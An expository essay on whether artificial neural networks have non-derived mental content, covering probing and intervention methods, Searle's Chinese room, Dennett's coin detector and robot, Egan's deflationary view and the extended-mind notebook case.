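# Non-derived content and the criteria for mental representation in artificial systems

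## Derived and non-derived content

A mental representation is an internal state of a person, an animal or perhaps a machine that stands for something else, usually something outside the system. Cognitive scientists explain much of behaviour by positing such states and describing what the brain does with them. Philosophers ask the more basic question of how a physical state inside a head could be about anything. The same question now comes up for artificial neural networks. Researchers often describe the numbers inside a network as representing a board position, a place or a fact, but it is not obvious whether the numbers really represent these things or whether this is only a convenient way to talk about the network.

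Three examples introduce the vocabulary: the written word "cat", a car's fuel gauge, and a person's belief that the cat is out.

### Aboutness, content and error

The word is about cats, the gauge is about the petrol in the tank, and the belief is about a particular cat. Philosophers call this property intentionality. *Intentionality* (Speaks 2007) gives "aboutness" as the closest synonym. Despite the name, the property has no special connection with intending. An intention to feed the cat has intentionality because it is about feeding the cat, but beliefs and maps have it too. The name "Zeus" also has intentionality because it purports to be about a god, even though that god does not exist.

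Modern use of the term "intentionality" goes back to the philosopher Franz Brentano, who claimed in 1874 that every mental phenomenon is directed at an object and that no physical phenomenon is. Philosophers have disputed both parts of this claim. Many doubt that pains and itches are about anything, although they are mental. Words and fuel gauges are also counterexamples, since they are clearly about things but are not mental.

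The content of a state is what it is about or what it represents as being the case. A belief can have the content that the cat is out, and a fuel gauge's needle at the halfway mark can have the content that the tank is half full. The word "cat" is neither true nor false, but it supplies part of the content of sentences that are. Two phrases can also pick out the same objects but differ in content. In an example that Speaks adapts from the philosopher W. V. Quine, the animals with hearts are the same animals that have kidneys, but "Dolly has a heart" and "Dolly has kidneys" differ in what they represent about her.

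The vehicle is what carries the content, such as the ink on the page, the position of the needle, or some pattern of activity in the believer's brain. Martínez (2025) explains in *Mental Representation* that the word is useful for talking about a state without deciding what content it carries, or whether it carries any.

A state misrepresents when its content doesn't fit the facts. The gauge may show half a tank when the tank is empty, and the person may believe that the cat is out while it sleeps in a wardrobe. Martínez lists room for misrepresentation among the widely agreed constraints on any theory of content. A simple causal theory, on which a state represents whatever causes it, fails to meet this constraint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) uses the case of Joan, whose belief that there is a cat usually comes from seeing cats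 but on one occasion comes from seeing a small fox. Joan has made a mistake, but on the causal theory the fox is one of the causes of beliefs of this type, so the belief had the content "a cat or a small fox" all along and is true. Any other apparent error would widen the content in the same way, and so would not count as an error. A workable theory therefore has to say which of a state's causes count towards its content.

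### Borrowed and unborrowed content

Brentano's defenders answer the problem of words and gauges by distinguishing derived from non-derived content. Content is derived when a thing has it only because an interpreter, a user or a convention assigns it. The marks that spell "cat" are about cats because English speakers use them that way, and if usage had gone differently they would have meant something else or nothing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about pictures and signposts, whose aboutness seems to come from the minds of the people who produce them. Content is non-derived (some writers say "original" or "underived") when a state has it without anyone interpreting the state or assigning a content to it. Beliefs seem to have content of this kind. As Adams and Aizawa (2001) point out in *The bounds of cognition*, no one agreed that a certain state of a human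 brain would be part of the thought that the cat is on the mat. Brentano's defenders can then narrow his claim to the more defensible one that only minds have non-derived intentionality.

This defence requires an explanation of the meaning of words in terms of the contents of minds. Speaks describes one well-developed attempt, in which a word's meaning in a community depends on what speakers mean by it, and what a speaker means depends on the beliefs she intends to produce in her audience. Critics reply that people also use language to think, with no audience in mind. Most philosophers nevertheless expect some explanation of this general kind to work.

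The fuel gauge differs from a word in that a float and some wiring connect its needle to the petrol whether or not anyone is in the car. But content also requires a standard of correctness, which this causal connection does not supply. When the float sticks, the needle still follows the float. Its position counts as a wrong reading because the designers built the needle to show the fuel level and drivers take it to do so. Adams and Aizawa's later essay *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* accordingly puts gas gauges in the same class as words and stop signs.

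Derived and non-derived content can be the same message. For example, a thought and a written note can both have the content that the cat is hungry, but different conditions give each of them this content. The example comes from Adams and Aizawa, and the blog post *Why doesn't the derived/non-derived distinction matter?* (2011) repeats it. Philosophers disagree about whether this difference in origin matters to cognition. Menary (2010), in *The holy grail of cognitivism*, concludes that it does not.

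If some content is derived from other content, the chain of derivation presumably has to end in content that is not derived. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) observes that if thoughts acquired their contents from meaningful speech, the non-derived content would simply belong to language instead of thought. A more radical option is to deny that any content is non-derived. Daniel Dennett takes this position, even for humans, while the philosopher John Searle holds that human minds have non-derived content and that computer programs as such do not.

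### Why "non-derived" does not mean "intrinsic"

Many authors treat "intrinsic" as another word for "non-derived". Adams and Aizawa (2001) join the two in a single phrase. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, define intrinsic meaning as meaning that does not depend on outside interpreters, and argue that it rests on a system's causal and historical relations to the world. This is consistent with their definition, but confusing for readers who know the stricter philosophical sense, in which an intrinsic property, such as mass, is one that a thing has regardless of its relations to anything else.

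In the stricter sense of "intrinsic", content can be non-derived without being intrinsic. A burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it, so two burns could match cell for cell and only one be a sunburn, regardless of anyone's opinion. Content may work the same way. Two people could be physical duplicates even though one learned to recognise cats from cats and the other from a different species that looks identical. If causal history fixes content, the first person's belief is about cats and the second person's is about the other animal. Nobody assigned either content, so both are non-derived, but neither is intrinsic because each depends on relations to things in the person's past. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, proponents of teleological theories, which tie content to biological function, tend to accept that physical duplicates can differ in this way.

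Content can be non-derived even when it concerns something people made. Adams and Aizawa note that there would be no mental images of cars if no one had invented the car, but that this historical fact does not make the content of such an image a matter of convention. Similarly, the fact that engineers built a network does not settle whether its contents are derived. It is more useful to ask how particular states came to stand for particular things. In SHRDLU, a language program that Terry Winograd developed at MIT in 1968, the programmer's rules determined what "red" and "block" corresponded to in a small virtual world. In a modern network, nobody normally assigns a meaning to each internal state, so any content these states have must either come from some other source or exist only in the descriptions that people give.

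### Four questions

Debates about minds and machines often slide between four questions:

1. Does a given state represent anything at all?
2. If it does, what fixes its content?
3. Is the process that uses the state a cognitive process?
4. Is the system conscious?

Martínez calls the first two the status question and the content question. Few theorists would count river pebbles as representations, and many would count some of the activity in the brain's visual pathways. Theorists disagree about cases in between, such as the alarm calls of vervet monkeys and the chemical signals bacteria use to detect how many of their kind are nearby. Even when theorists are confident that a state represents something, they still have to explain what it represents. Place cells are neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location, and many researchers take them to represent places rather than,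 say, days of the week. A theory of content should explain why that interpretation is right.

A system can represent something without thinking, as the fuel gauge does. Even states with non-derived content might not be enough for cognition. Coelho Mollo and Millière state that showing a language model's states to be connected to the world in the right way would not show that the model understands or knows anything. Cognition may also occur without consciousness. Adams and Aizawa assume, without arguing for it, that some cognitive processes are not conscious to anyone.

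The dispute over non-derived content concerns the first three questions, and most participants leave consciousness aside. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* describes philosophers who hold that what it is like to think a thought determines, wholly or partly, what the thought is about. If they are right, no one can fully answer the content question without also answering the question about consciousness.

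Adams and Aizawa defend the criterion of non-derived content, which is that a process is cognitive only if it involves states whose content does not come from an interpreter, user or convention. A second proposed criterion, the possible-futures requirement, is that a system is cognitive only if its internal model lets it work out what would follow from actions it has not taken. A system could in principle satisfy one criterion and fail the other, because the first concerns where content comes from and the second concerns what the system can do with it.

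### Looking inside a neural network

Applying either criterion to an artificial system requires a way to examine its internal states. A neural network consists of many simple units arranged in successive layers. Each unit receives numbers from units in the previous layer, multiplies them by adjustable weights, combines the results and passes on a new number. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the network does well at its task, such as predicting the next word of a text. The numbers that a layer's units produce for a given input are called the layer's activations, and together they form a list, or vector. Researchers usually mean such a vector when they refer to a network's internal state. The vector is the candidate vehicle, but inspecting its numbers alone does not reveal what content it has.

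A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen piece of information from a network's activations. Suppose they suspect that a network tracks whether the cat in a story is indoors or out. They run many stories through the network, record the activations at one layer, label each record "in" or "out", and train the probe to predict the labels. A linear probe computes ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the vector of activations, W and b are numbers that the probe learns, and g turns the result into a guess ŷ. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the linear classifier probe as a tool for finding out what each layer contributes. If the probe does well on stories it has not seen, the information is present in the activations. If it does badly, the information may be missing, or the probe may be too simple to extract it, as *Understanding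 AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests.

A probe that scores well might have learned the task by itself and owe little to how the network arranges its information. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) reviews attempts to check for this. Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each type of word a random label and trained a second probe to predict the labels. Random labels have no linguistic pattern, so a probe that predicts them well has mostly memorised them. Accuracy does not separate the two tasks clearly. Voita and Titov (2020) found 97.5 per cent accuracy on a real task and 91.9 per cent on the random one at the same layer. They then measured how much data it would take to transmit the labels to someone who already had the activations, which penalises memorising. The real task took 85 kilobits and the random one took 470.

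Even a probe that passes these checks shows only that a researcher can extract the information, not that the network uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, remarks that early work largely assumed the network does use it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example in which this assumption fails. A tiny network adds three whole numbers using three internal units. The first unit holds the sum of the first two numbers, the second holds the sum of all three, and the third holds the third number alone. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so only the second unit affects the answer. Given 2, 3 and 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the network outputs 9. A probe on the first unit recovers the sum of the first two numbers perfectly, but the network does not produce its answer by adding 2 and 3 and then adding 4 to the result.

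Martínez makes a similar point about the rings in a tree stump. An onlooker can count them to learn the tree's age, but nothing in the tree reads them, which makes it awkward to call them representations for the tree. It is similarly awkward to call information in an artificial system a representation for that system if only a probe reads it.

The remedy is an activation intervention, in which researchers change the internal state directly and see whether the network's behaviour changes as their hypothesis predicts. In the adding network, changing the first unit from 5 to 50 leaves the output at 9, while raising the middle unit by one makes it 10. In larger networks, researchers may instead erase a property from the activations. Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed the directions from which a probe could read the property and measured how the network's behaviour changed. As a control, they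 removed the same number of random directions, since any damage might impair a network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes that probes should be used to generate hypotheses, which interventions or other methods then have to confirm.

The gap between what a probe can read and what a model uses also appears in full-sized models. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares Chameleon-7B and BAGEL, two models in which probes were informative at a key layer. Intervening on a single direction in Chameleon-7B had a spatially selective effect of 33.2 percentage points. In the part of BAGEL that handles understanding, the effect was −7.3 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and removing a larger set of directions produced no selective effect either. The paper suggests that the information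 in BAGEL is entangled with the model's general abilities, so removing it would disturb much else. If so, a failed intervention is weaker evidence that a model doesn't use the information than the adding network might suggest.

A successful intervention also leaves some questions about content open. If pushing a network's activations in one direction makes it continue a story as though the cat were out, then the network uses that direction. But the direction could mean that the cat is out, or only that someone has opened a door. Which it means depends partly on what determines content, and settling that requires philosophical theory as well as experiment.

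## The Chinese room and the coin detector: is any content original?

Searle uses the Chinese room thought experiment to argue that no program could give a computer the kind of content that human thoughts have. Dennett opposes Searle's view of human thought, and uses a thought experiment about a vending machine's coin detector to argue that what a person's thoughts mean is as much a matter of interpretation as what the machine's states mean.

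### Searle's room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argues against what he calls strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things and that the program explains how people understand them too. He does not object to weak AI, which treats computers as useful tools for studying the mind. His main example is a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. If a story said that a man's hamburger arrived burnt and that he stormed out of the restaurant without paying, the program could use stored information about restaurants to answer that he did not eat the hamburger, although the story never mentions this. Searle says his argument applies equally to Winograd's SHRDLU.

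Searle imagines himself locked in a room, knowing no Chinese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing and rules in English for matching the symbols in one batch with those in another. The rules identify symbols only by their shapes and tell him which ones to hand back. He doesn't know that the people outside call the batches a script, a story and some questions, or that they call the rules a program. He gets so good at following the rules that his replies look like a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, and to an outsider both sets of answers seem equally good. But he understands only the English stories.

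The paper does not number its premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A program is a set of rules for manipulating symbols by their shapes. It has a syntax (rules about form) but no semantics (meanings for the symbols).
2. The man in the room can follow all the rules of such a program without knowing what any symbol means.
3. Following a program is therefore not enough to make the symbols mean something to whoever or whatever follows it.
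4. Understanding a story requires that its symbols mean something to the one who understands it.
5. A computer therefore does not understand a story merely because it runs a program, however good its answers are.

Searle concludes that a computer's symbols mean something only to the people who program and use it, so their content is derived. Some critics now make a similar claim about language models. Searle thinks people say that an automatic door "knows" when to open because tools serve human purposes, which makes it natural to describe tools as if they had purposes too.

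Searle denies only that running a program is sufficient for thinking. He accepts that machines can think, because he regards human bodies and brains as machines. He also accepts that an artefact with the same causal powers as a brain could think, and he leaves open whether a different chemistry could supply those powers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, his broader target is functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by their causal roles, whether neurons or transistors play them.

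### The systems reply and the robot reply

Many critics accept that the man doesn't understand Chinese but point out that he is only one part of a system, which also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols. According to the systems reply, the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't, just as a Chinese speaker understands Chinese even though no single neuron in their brain does.

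Searle responds by supposing that the man memorises the rules and symbols and does all the work in his head, so that the whole system is inside him. The man still understands no Chinese, and Searle infers that the system doesn't either, because it is now a part of him. This inference is not valid as it stands, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks. For example, a man's heart may weigh 300 grams, while the man weighs much more.

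Defenders of the reply can therefore say that the man now contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle answers that the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one has only rules about which squiggle follows which. He says the only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding is that it produces the right answers, and the example was meant to show that right answers are not enough. He adds that the stomach would also understand things by this standard, since one can describe digestion as information processing.

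Searle is right that good answers alone do not prove that the system understands, but the man's ignorance of Chinese does not settle the question either. Settling it would require an independent account of what could give the system's symbols meaning.

The robot reply puts the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols have causal connections to the things they are supposed to be about. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* links this reply to causal theories of reference, which explain what a term refers to by its causal connections to things in the world. Searle first observes that the reply concedes his main point, because it adds something to the program. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Without his knowing it, some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the robot's limbs.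 He is still only matching shapes, and he concludes that neither he nor the robot has any relevant intentional states.

Supporters of the robot reply can give up strong AI, as Searle defines it, and still maintain that a robot could have states with content. Searle's argument against this more modest claim again relies on what the man inside knows. But if a symbol's content depends on its connections to the camera and to the objects in front of it, those connections exist whether or not the man knows about them. The philosopher Ruth Millikan calls it "meaning rationalism" to assume that thinkers have a special, inside access to what their own thoughts mean. Without some such assumption, the robot version of the room does not show that the robot's symbols are meaningless. The robot reply is also incomplete, because causal connections alone do not distinguish correct from incorrect uses of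 a symbol, which was the problem with Joan and the fox.

Searle also considers a robot that behaves exactly like a person and has a computer simulating every synapse of a human brain. He concedes that it would be rational to credit this robot with intentionality if we knew nothing more about it, but thinks we should change our minds on learning that a formal program accounts for its behaviour. We credit dogs and apes with mental states, he says, partly because they are made of similar stuff to us. However, Searle also grants that human beings are instances of any number of programs, so having a program can't by itself disqualify the robot. He needs the further claim, which defenders of strong AI deny, that the program alone accounts for the robot's behaviour while something other than a program accounts for ours.

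### The coin detector in Panama

Dennett's example, from a 1987 essay, is the coin detector in an American soft-drink machine, which he calls a "two-bitser" after the slang term for a quarter. When someone inserts a quarter, the detector goes into an internal state, Q, and the machine accepts the coin. It also goes into Q when someone inserts a good enough slug, or fake coin. We would naturally say that Q means "US quarter here now" and that the slug has caused an error. But the physics is equally consistent with Q meaning "quarter or slug of this type", in which case the detector has made no mistake. We prefer the first description because the people who design, own and use these machines want them to detect quarters.

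Suppose someone ships the detector to Panama and installs it in a drinks machine. The Panamanian quarter-balboa has a different design from the US quarter, but those minted between 1966 and 1984 match it in weight, size and material because American mints struck them from the same stock. Standard vending machines can't distinguish the two coins. The detector therefore goes into the same physical state for quarter-balboas that it used to go into for quarters. A US quarter is now the wrong coin, even though nothing inside the detector has changed.

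What does its state mean on the first day in Panama? The answer depends on which facts fix the content.

| What fixes the content | In the United States | On the first day in Panama |
|---|---|---|
| What the detector physically responds to | Any object with the right size, weight and material | The same |
| What its designers built it for | US quarter | US quarter, so accepting a quarter-balboa is an error |
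| What its present owner chose it for | US quarter | Quarter-balboa, so accepting one is correct |

Dennett follows Millikan in giving the last of these answers. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise holder chose the detector for its ability to recognise quarter-balboas, its first acceptance of one is correct. If the detector arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, and later ones mean "quarter-balboa" only once someone sees that it is useful and starts using it. Dennett also imagines a detector with a counter that already stands at 1,435,792 when it arrives. The counter records its past, but it is hard to see how that record would determine what the next acceptance means.

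Searle could agree with all of this, because he thinks the detector's states don't literally mean anything. The dispute begins when Dennett treats people the same way. Suppose Jones has lived all his life among horses and then travels to a planet with a different species that looks just like them. He sees one of these animals through a window. Does he falsely believe that he is seeing a horse, or truly believe that he is seeing one of the local animals? Those who believe in original content say there is a fact about what Jones believes, even if nobody can find out what it is. Dennett thinks that if two interpretations fit everything else about Jones equally well, no further fact makes either one correct.

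This view goes with what Dennett calls the intentional stance. We take this stance towards a system when we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. The system can be a person, a chess computer or a vending machine. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* describes Dennett as holding that intentionality is rooted in a stance we are free to adopt or not, and notes that critics have attacked this idea, often intemperately.

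Searle, one of the critics, holds that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, so a theory that says otherwise is false. He argues that if having a mind depended on the beholder, anyone could decide that hurricanes have minds and people don't. Dennett can reply that the intentional stance works far better for some things than for others. Treating a hurricane as a believer adds nothing to a weather forecast, while people are very difficult to predict in any other way. This reply doesn't give Searle the difference in kind he wants, because how well the stance works is a matter of degree.

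### The robot and its sleeping owner

Dennett's next thought experiment concerns someone who wants to experience life in the 25th century and can only do so by sleeping in a hibernation capsule until 2401. A fixed shelter for the capsule would be vulnerable if, say, a motorway were built through it. The traveller therefore builds a giant robot to carry the capsule, find energy and avoid danger. Nobody will be awake to steer the robot, so it has to make its own plans, learn from its mistakes, and compete or cooperate with other robots. It also monitors its own internal states and can report what it takes them to mean. It may embark on projects that last a century, and another robot might persuade it to abandon its original mission.

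Anyone who thinks that artefacts have only derived content must say this about the robot too. Dennett then argues as follows:

1. The robot's states have only derived content, because it is an artefact that someone built for a purpose.
2. Natural selection produced human beings as "survival machines" for their genes, as the biologist Richard Dawkins put it in 1976.
3. Human beings therefore stand to natural selection as the robot stands to its designer.
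4. Human mental states therefore have only derived content as well.

One way to resist this conclusion is to reject the first step. The philosopher Fred Dretske told Dennett that an artefact could not have original intentionality when it was created but could acquire it later by learning, since its states would then gain functions that no engineer had assigned. Jerry Fodor, another philosopher who believes in original content, objected that Dretske needs a sharp line between the period when a state is acquiring its meaning and the period when it can be wrong. Any such line looks arbitrary. Dennett added that if trial and error can give a state a function within one lifetime, it should also be able to do so over many generations. This is a good reason not to give learning a special status, but it doesn't support the claim that the resulting content is derived.

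### Does natural selection confer content?

The other way to resist Dennett's conclusion is to reject the comparison in the third step. A fuel gauge gets its content from people who have thoughts about fuel, but natural selection has no thoughts, and so has no content of its own to pass on. Dennett agrees that selection has no thoughts, and says that the process involves no representation at all. *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"* quotes a nineteenth-century critic of Darwin who was appalled by the idea that one could make a perfect machine without knowing how to make it. Dennett thinks that the critic understood the theory correctly and that the idea is true.

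Selection can still supply a standard of correctness. Hearts pump blood and also make noise, but they spread through animal populations because they pump blood. This fact about the causes of past reproductive success gives a sense in which a heart that beats without moving blood is failing. Similarly, if an internal state spread because it occurred in the presence of predators, there is a sense in which it ought to occur when a predator is present and not otherwise. Dennett says that nature "appreciates" such reasons without representing them, but the facts can be described without this metaphor. A designer can also set a standard, but does so through an intention that already has content.

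Dennett's argument therefore uses "derived" in two senses. In the strict sense, content is derived if an interpreter, a user or a convention fixes it. Natural selection is none of these, so any content it fixes is non-derived by definition. In a looser sense, content is derived if it depends on something outside the system that has it. Human content probably is derived in this looser sense, but so are many properties that nobody assigned. For example, a burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it. The argument starts with a robot whose content is derived in the strict sense and ends with human content that is derived only in the loose sense.

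Dennett says that if anything has original intentionality, it is natural selection. It seems more accurate to say that selection is a source of content but has none itself, and that the states of organisms are the first things in the chain to have it. On this view, the regress of derivation stops without requiring a mysterious kind of meaning, as Dennett wanted.

This reply does not resolve Dennett's worry about determinacy. Many animals, from fish to humans, have visual machinery that is very sensitive to symmetry about a vertical axis. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg suggested that this is because, before there were churches and suspension bridges, almost the only things that looked symmetrical in this way were other animals facing the viewer. The machinery's signal might therefore mean "symmetrical pattern on the retina", "someone is looking at you" or "predator, rival or mate".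 If a church façade triggers the signal, the signal is true on the first interpretation but false on the second. One could ask the engineer of a human-made detector what she intended its signal to mean, but this machinery evolved without a designer. Dennett concludes that no interpretation is uniquely correct.

That conclusion is weaker than the claim that the signal has no content. The facts about selection might rule out most interpretations, such as "it is Tuesday", but leave several open. The signal's content could then be real but imprecise. Theories that fix content by function narrow the range further, with varying success.

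The definitional reply also creates a problem for anyone who agrees with Searle. If content counts as non-derived whenever nobody assigned it, artefacts can have non-derived content too. The robot's owner chose its original goals and sensors, but suppose the robot learns, two hundred years later, to recognise a danger the owner never thought of. Nobody assigned the new state its content. Anyone who uses this reply to defend the claim that human content is non-derived against Dennett must therefore give up the principle that artefacts have only derived content.

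### Egan's deflationary view

Frances Egan (2014), in *How to Think about Mental Content*, draws a more general conclusion from the problem of determinacy. She accepts that the brain contains vehicles, which are real and cause behaviour, but denies that a scientific theory of how they work needs to credit them with content about the outside world.

Her example is a model of reaching from the neuroscientists Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise. In this model, the brain first works out the hand's position from the joint angles, h = f(θ). It then subtracts the hand's position from the target's position, d = t − h, and converts the difference into a change in joint angles, Δθ = g(d). The second step is ordinary vector subtraction. A sailor who knew the distance and bearing from port to both his ship and some buried treasure could use the same calculation to plot his course.

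Egan calls the vectors in this model the mathematical content of the brain states. The model has the same mathematical content whether it describes an arm or a ship. She calls the positions of the hand and the cup the cognitive content. Theorists add cognitive content in what she calls a gloss, an informal description that connects the mathematics to the ability they want to explain.

To defend this division, she imagines a mechanism named Visua that helps animals on Earth see depth. Its states correlate with the edges of objects, so theorists say that it represents edges. On another planet, where light behaves differently, a physically identical mechanism has states that correlate with shadows, and tracking shadows helps the animals there see. A publisher wants to sell the same textbook on both planets, so the author writes that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category that includes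 edges and shadows. Sales on Earth fall because readers wanted to know how animals see edges and now have to look it up in an appendix. Egan argues that the readers' interests, and not the science, favour "edge" over "edgedow".

She treats error in the same way. In dim light on Earth, Visua may respond to a shadow as it normally responds to an edge, but it still performs its usual computation. We say it has misrepresented the shadow because we judge it by the task of seeing where objects are.

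In her book *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), Egan extends this account to everyday talk of beliefs and to perceptual experience. Her *Brains Blog* precis of the book makes three claims. First, calling a state a representation does not presuppose any special relation between the state and what it is about. Second, the same kind of state could have had a different content or none. Third, people always attribute content for some practical purpose, so a state is accurate or inaccurate only relative to a gloss.

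If Egan is right, there might be no fact about what a machine's internal states mean beyond the facts about how they arise and what they do. "Quarter", "quarter-balboa" and "disc of this weight and size" would each be a useful gloss on the coin detector's state for some purpose, though a gloss still has to fit the state's causes and uses. Egan says the same about the states posited by computational theories of the human brain, so her view doesn't support Searle's contrast between brains and programs.

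Realists reply that Egan's arguments do not establish so much. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, argues that a state may be hard to assign an exact content without representing nothing, and without its content depending on our interests. An aneroid barometer can serve as an altimeter or as a tyre gauge, and what it measures depends on the system it is part of. Orlandi also asks why glosses work. When we say that someone believes it is raining, we pick out a state that leads to rain-related behaviour and not to uncontrollable laughter. A realist can explain this by saying that the state represents rain.

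Egan's alternative explanation appeals to correlations between internal states and the environment. A reader of her precis objected that choosing the relevant correlations already requires interpreting what the system is doing. She replied that scientists use content to describe the ability they want to explain, but that their final explanation need not mention it. This answers the objection as a point of logic, but whether real explanations in neuroscience can do without content is an empirical question. Heemskerk, in *Decoding cognitive neuroscience*, presents a case study in which content meets Egan's own conditions for belonging to the theory proper.

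Other critics doubt that her position is stable. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, call its two halves "uneasy bedfellows". Egan answers in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies* that scientists want theories that hold even in environments where a particular gloss would not apply, which is a reason to keep theory and gloss separate. *Troubles with mathematical contents* argues that her mathematical contents fail widely accepted tests for a theory of content, including determinacy. *Deflating deflationism about mental representation* suggests that if arguments like hers succeed, we should conclude that some cognition has no content.

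Neander, in *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist*, thinks that such views may collapse into dualism, eliminativism (the denial that there is any content) or naturalism when pressed. One difficulty is that a gloss is useful to somebody for some purpose, and purposes themselves have content. If the content of the theorist's purposes is more than a gloss, the deflationary view is not true of all content. If it is only another gloss, it is unclear who finds that gloss useful.

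### The argument from rational error

Bielecka and Miłkowski, in *Representationalism and Rationality*, argue that there must be real mental representations because rational agents make mistakes. By a rational agent they mean one that generally chooses suitable means to its goals. Their example is Alice, a student who waits for the direct bus to her university. The stop has no timetable, but she remembers that the bus usually comes at 9.05. She doesn't know that the service ended the day before. Waiting will not get her to the university, but it would be unfair to call her irrational. The argument is as follows:

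1. Alice is instrumentally rational.
2. If she is rational and represents her situation well enough, she chooses means that are likely to achieve her goal.
3. She has chosen a means that is not likely to achieve it.
4. So either she is not rational or she does not represent her situation well enough.
5. Since she is rational, she does not represent her situation well enough.

Bielecka and Miłkowski say the same about a dog that searches the garden for a bone its owner has already removed, so the argument does not depend on language.

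The argument is valid, but its fifth step is too weak, because a creature with no representations at all would also fail to represent its situation well enough. To show that Alice *mis*represents her situation, the argument needs the further claim that she falsely believes the bus is still running. This claim is defended as the simplest explanation of why she is sitting at the stop. That defense is convincing for Alice but less so for the dog, which may have learned only to go to a certain spot.

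Bielecka and Miłkowski also use the example against the intentional stance. An interpreter who works out what a rational agent ought to believe will tend to attribute true beliefs, and Dennett admits that his account of mistakes is incomplete. Bielecka and Miłkowski argue that attributing a false belief to Alice preserves her rationality, but that interpretation-based theories offer no systematic way to attribute unintended errors of this kind.

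A second version of the argument concerns processes inside a person. In experiments, people learn to hold back certain actions in response to masked signals, which they are not aware of seeing. Bielecka and Miłkowski therefore attribute the initial error and its correction to a mechanism in the brain.

Bielecka and Miłkowski do not think that every self-correcting device represents something. The Watt governor keeps a steam engine at a steady speed, but it cannot check whether its own measurement is accurate. A controller that compared two independent speed readings, and adjusted itself when they disagreed, would come closer. By this standard the coin detector has no content of its own, because nothing in it changes when it accepts a slug. Dennett's robot might well meet the standard, since it learns from its mistakes. Bielecka and Miłkowski say that many artificial neural networks do not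 meet it, because they stop changing after training. They accept that a network that kept updating itself could track its own accuracy.

They acknowledge that they have not refuted every form of instrumentalism. Someone who thinks that rationality and learning are themselves only useful ways of describing a system can reject the first premise. Less drastically, Egan can agree that Alice's false belief belongs in any sensible account of her morning but maintain that it is part of the gloss. If someone tells Alice about the cancellation, she will get up and find another route. Bielecka and Miłkowski will say that she has corrected a false belief, while Egan will say that one physical state has replaced another and that we find it helpful to call the first one false. Deciding between them would require a case in which a state's accuracy, and not just its physical properties, affects what the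 system does next. Mechanisms that monitor their own errors are the most promising candidates.

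## Otto's notebook: non-derived content as the mark of the cognitive

This section assumes, against Dennett, that some states have content that nobody assigned to them. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa propose that a process can be cognitive only if it involves such content. They developed the proposal in reply to an argument that a notebook can be part of a person's mind, and the notebook is still a good test of what the proposal implies.

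### Otto and Inga

Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and sets off. Otto has mild Alzheimer's disease, so he carries a notebook everywhere and writes down anything useful he learns. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in the notebook, and sets off too. Clark and Chalmers (1998) use this example in *The Extended Mind* to argue that some of Otto's beliefs are outside his head.

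Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Philosophers call this a dispositional belief, which is a belief that someone has without currently thinking about it. The argument about Otto runs roughly as follows:

1. Inga's stored memory of the address is part of her mind, even while she is thinking about something else.
2. The entry in Otto's notebook guides his reasoning and actions in the same way that Inga's stored memory guides hers.
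3. If a process would count as cognitive inside the head, it also counts as cognitive outside it.
4. Therefore the entry is part of Otto's mind, even before he looks it up.

The third step is known as the parity principle. In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark supports it with an example from the computer game Tetris, in which players turn falling blocks to fit the gaps below. A player can turn a block in imagination or press a button that turns it on the screen. Clark then imagines Martians born with circuitry in their heads that turns the image just as the button does. Clark says we would call this mental rotation, so we need a reason other than location to treat the button differently.

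Clark and Chalmers count a tool as part of its user's mind only if it is reliably available, the user trusts it more or less automatically, and the information in it is easy to reach. Otto's notebook meets these requirements. According to Clark, a book in his home library does not. He also excludes a phone with access to Google, because people don't automatically trust what they find there.

A common objection is that Otto at first believes only that the address is in his notebook, and comes to believe that the museum is on 53rd Street when he reads the entry. Clark replies that one could equally say that Inga at first believes only that the address is in her memory. Nobody describes Inga this way, because she uses her memory without having beliefs about it, and Otto uses his notebook just as habitually. This answers the objection as it stands, but the notebook may differ from Inga's memory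 in some other way.

### The content condition and the causal condition

Adams and Aizawa agree that the skull has no special importance. They think we should first work out what makes a process cognitive and then look for where such processes occur. They don't offer a full definition, but they state two conditions they consider necessary.

Adams and Aizawa's content condition is that cognitive states must involve non-derived content. Their causal condition is that cognitive processes form a kind, or a family of kinds, with shared underlying causal mechanisms, so producing the same behaviour as a thinking person is not enough for cognition. They leave it to cognitive science to discover which kinds of processes, operating on non-derived representations, make up cognition.

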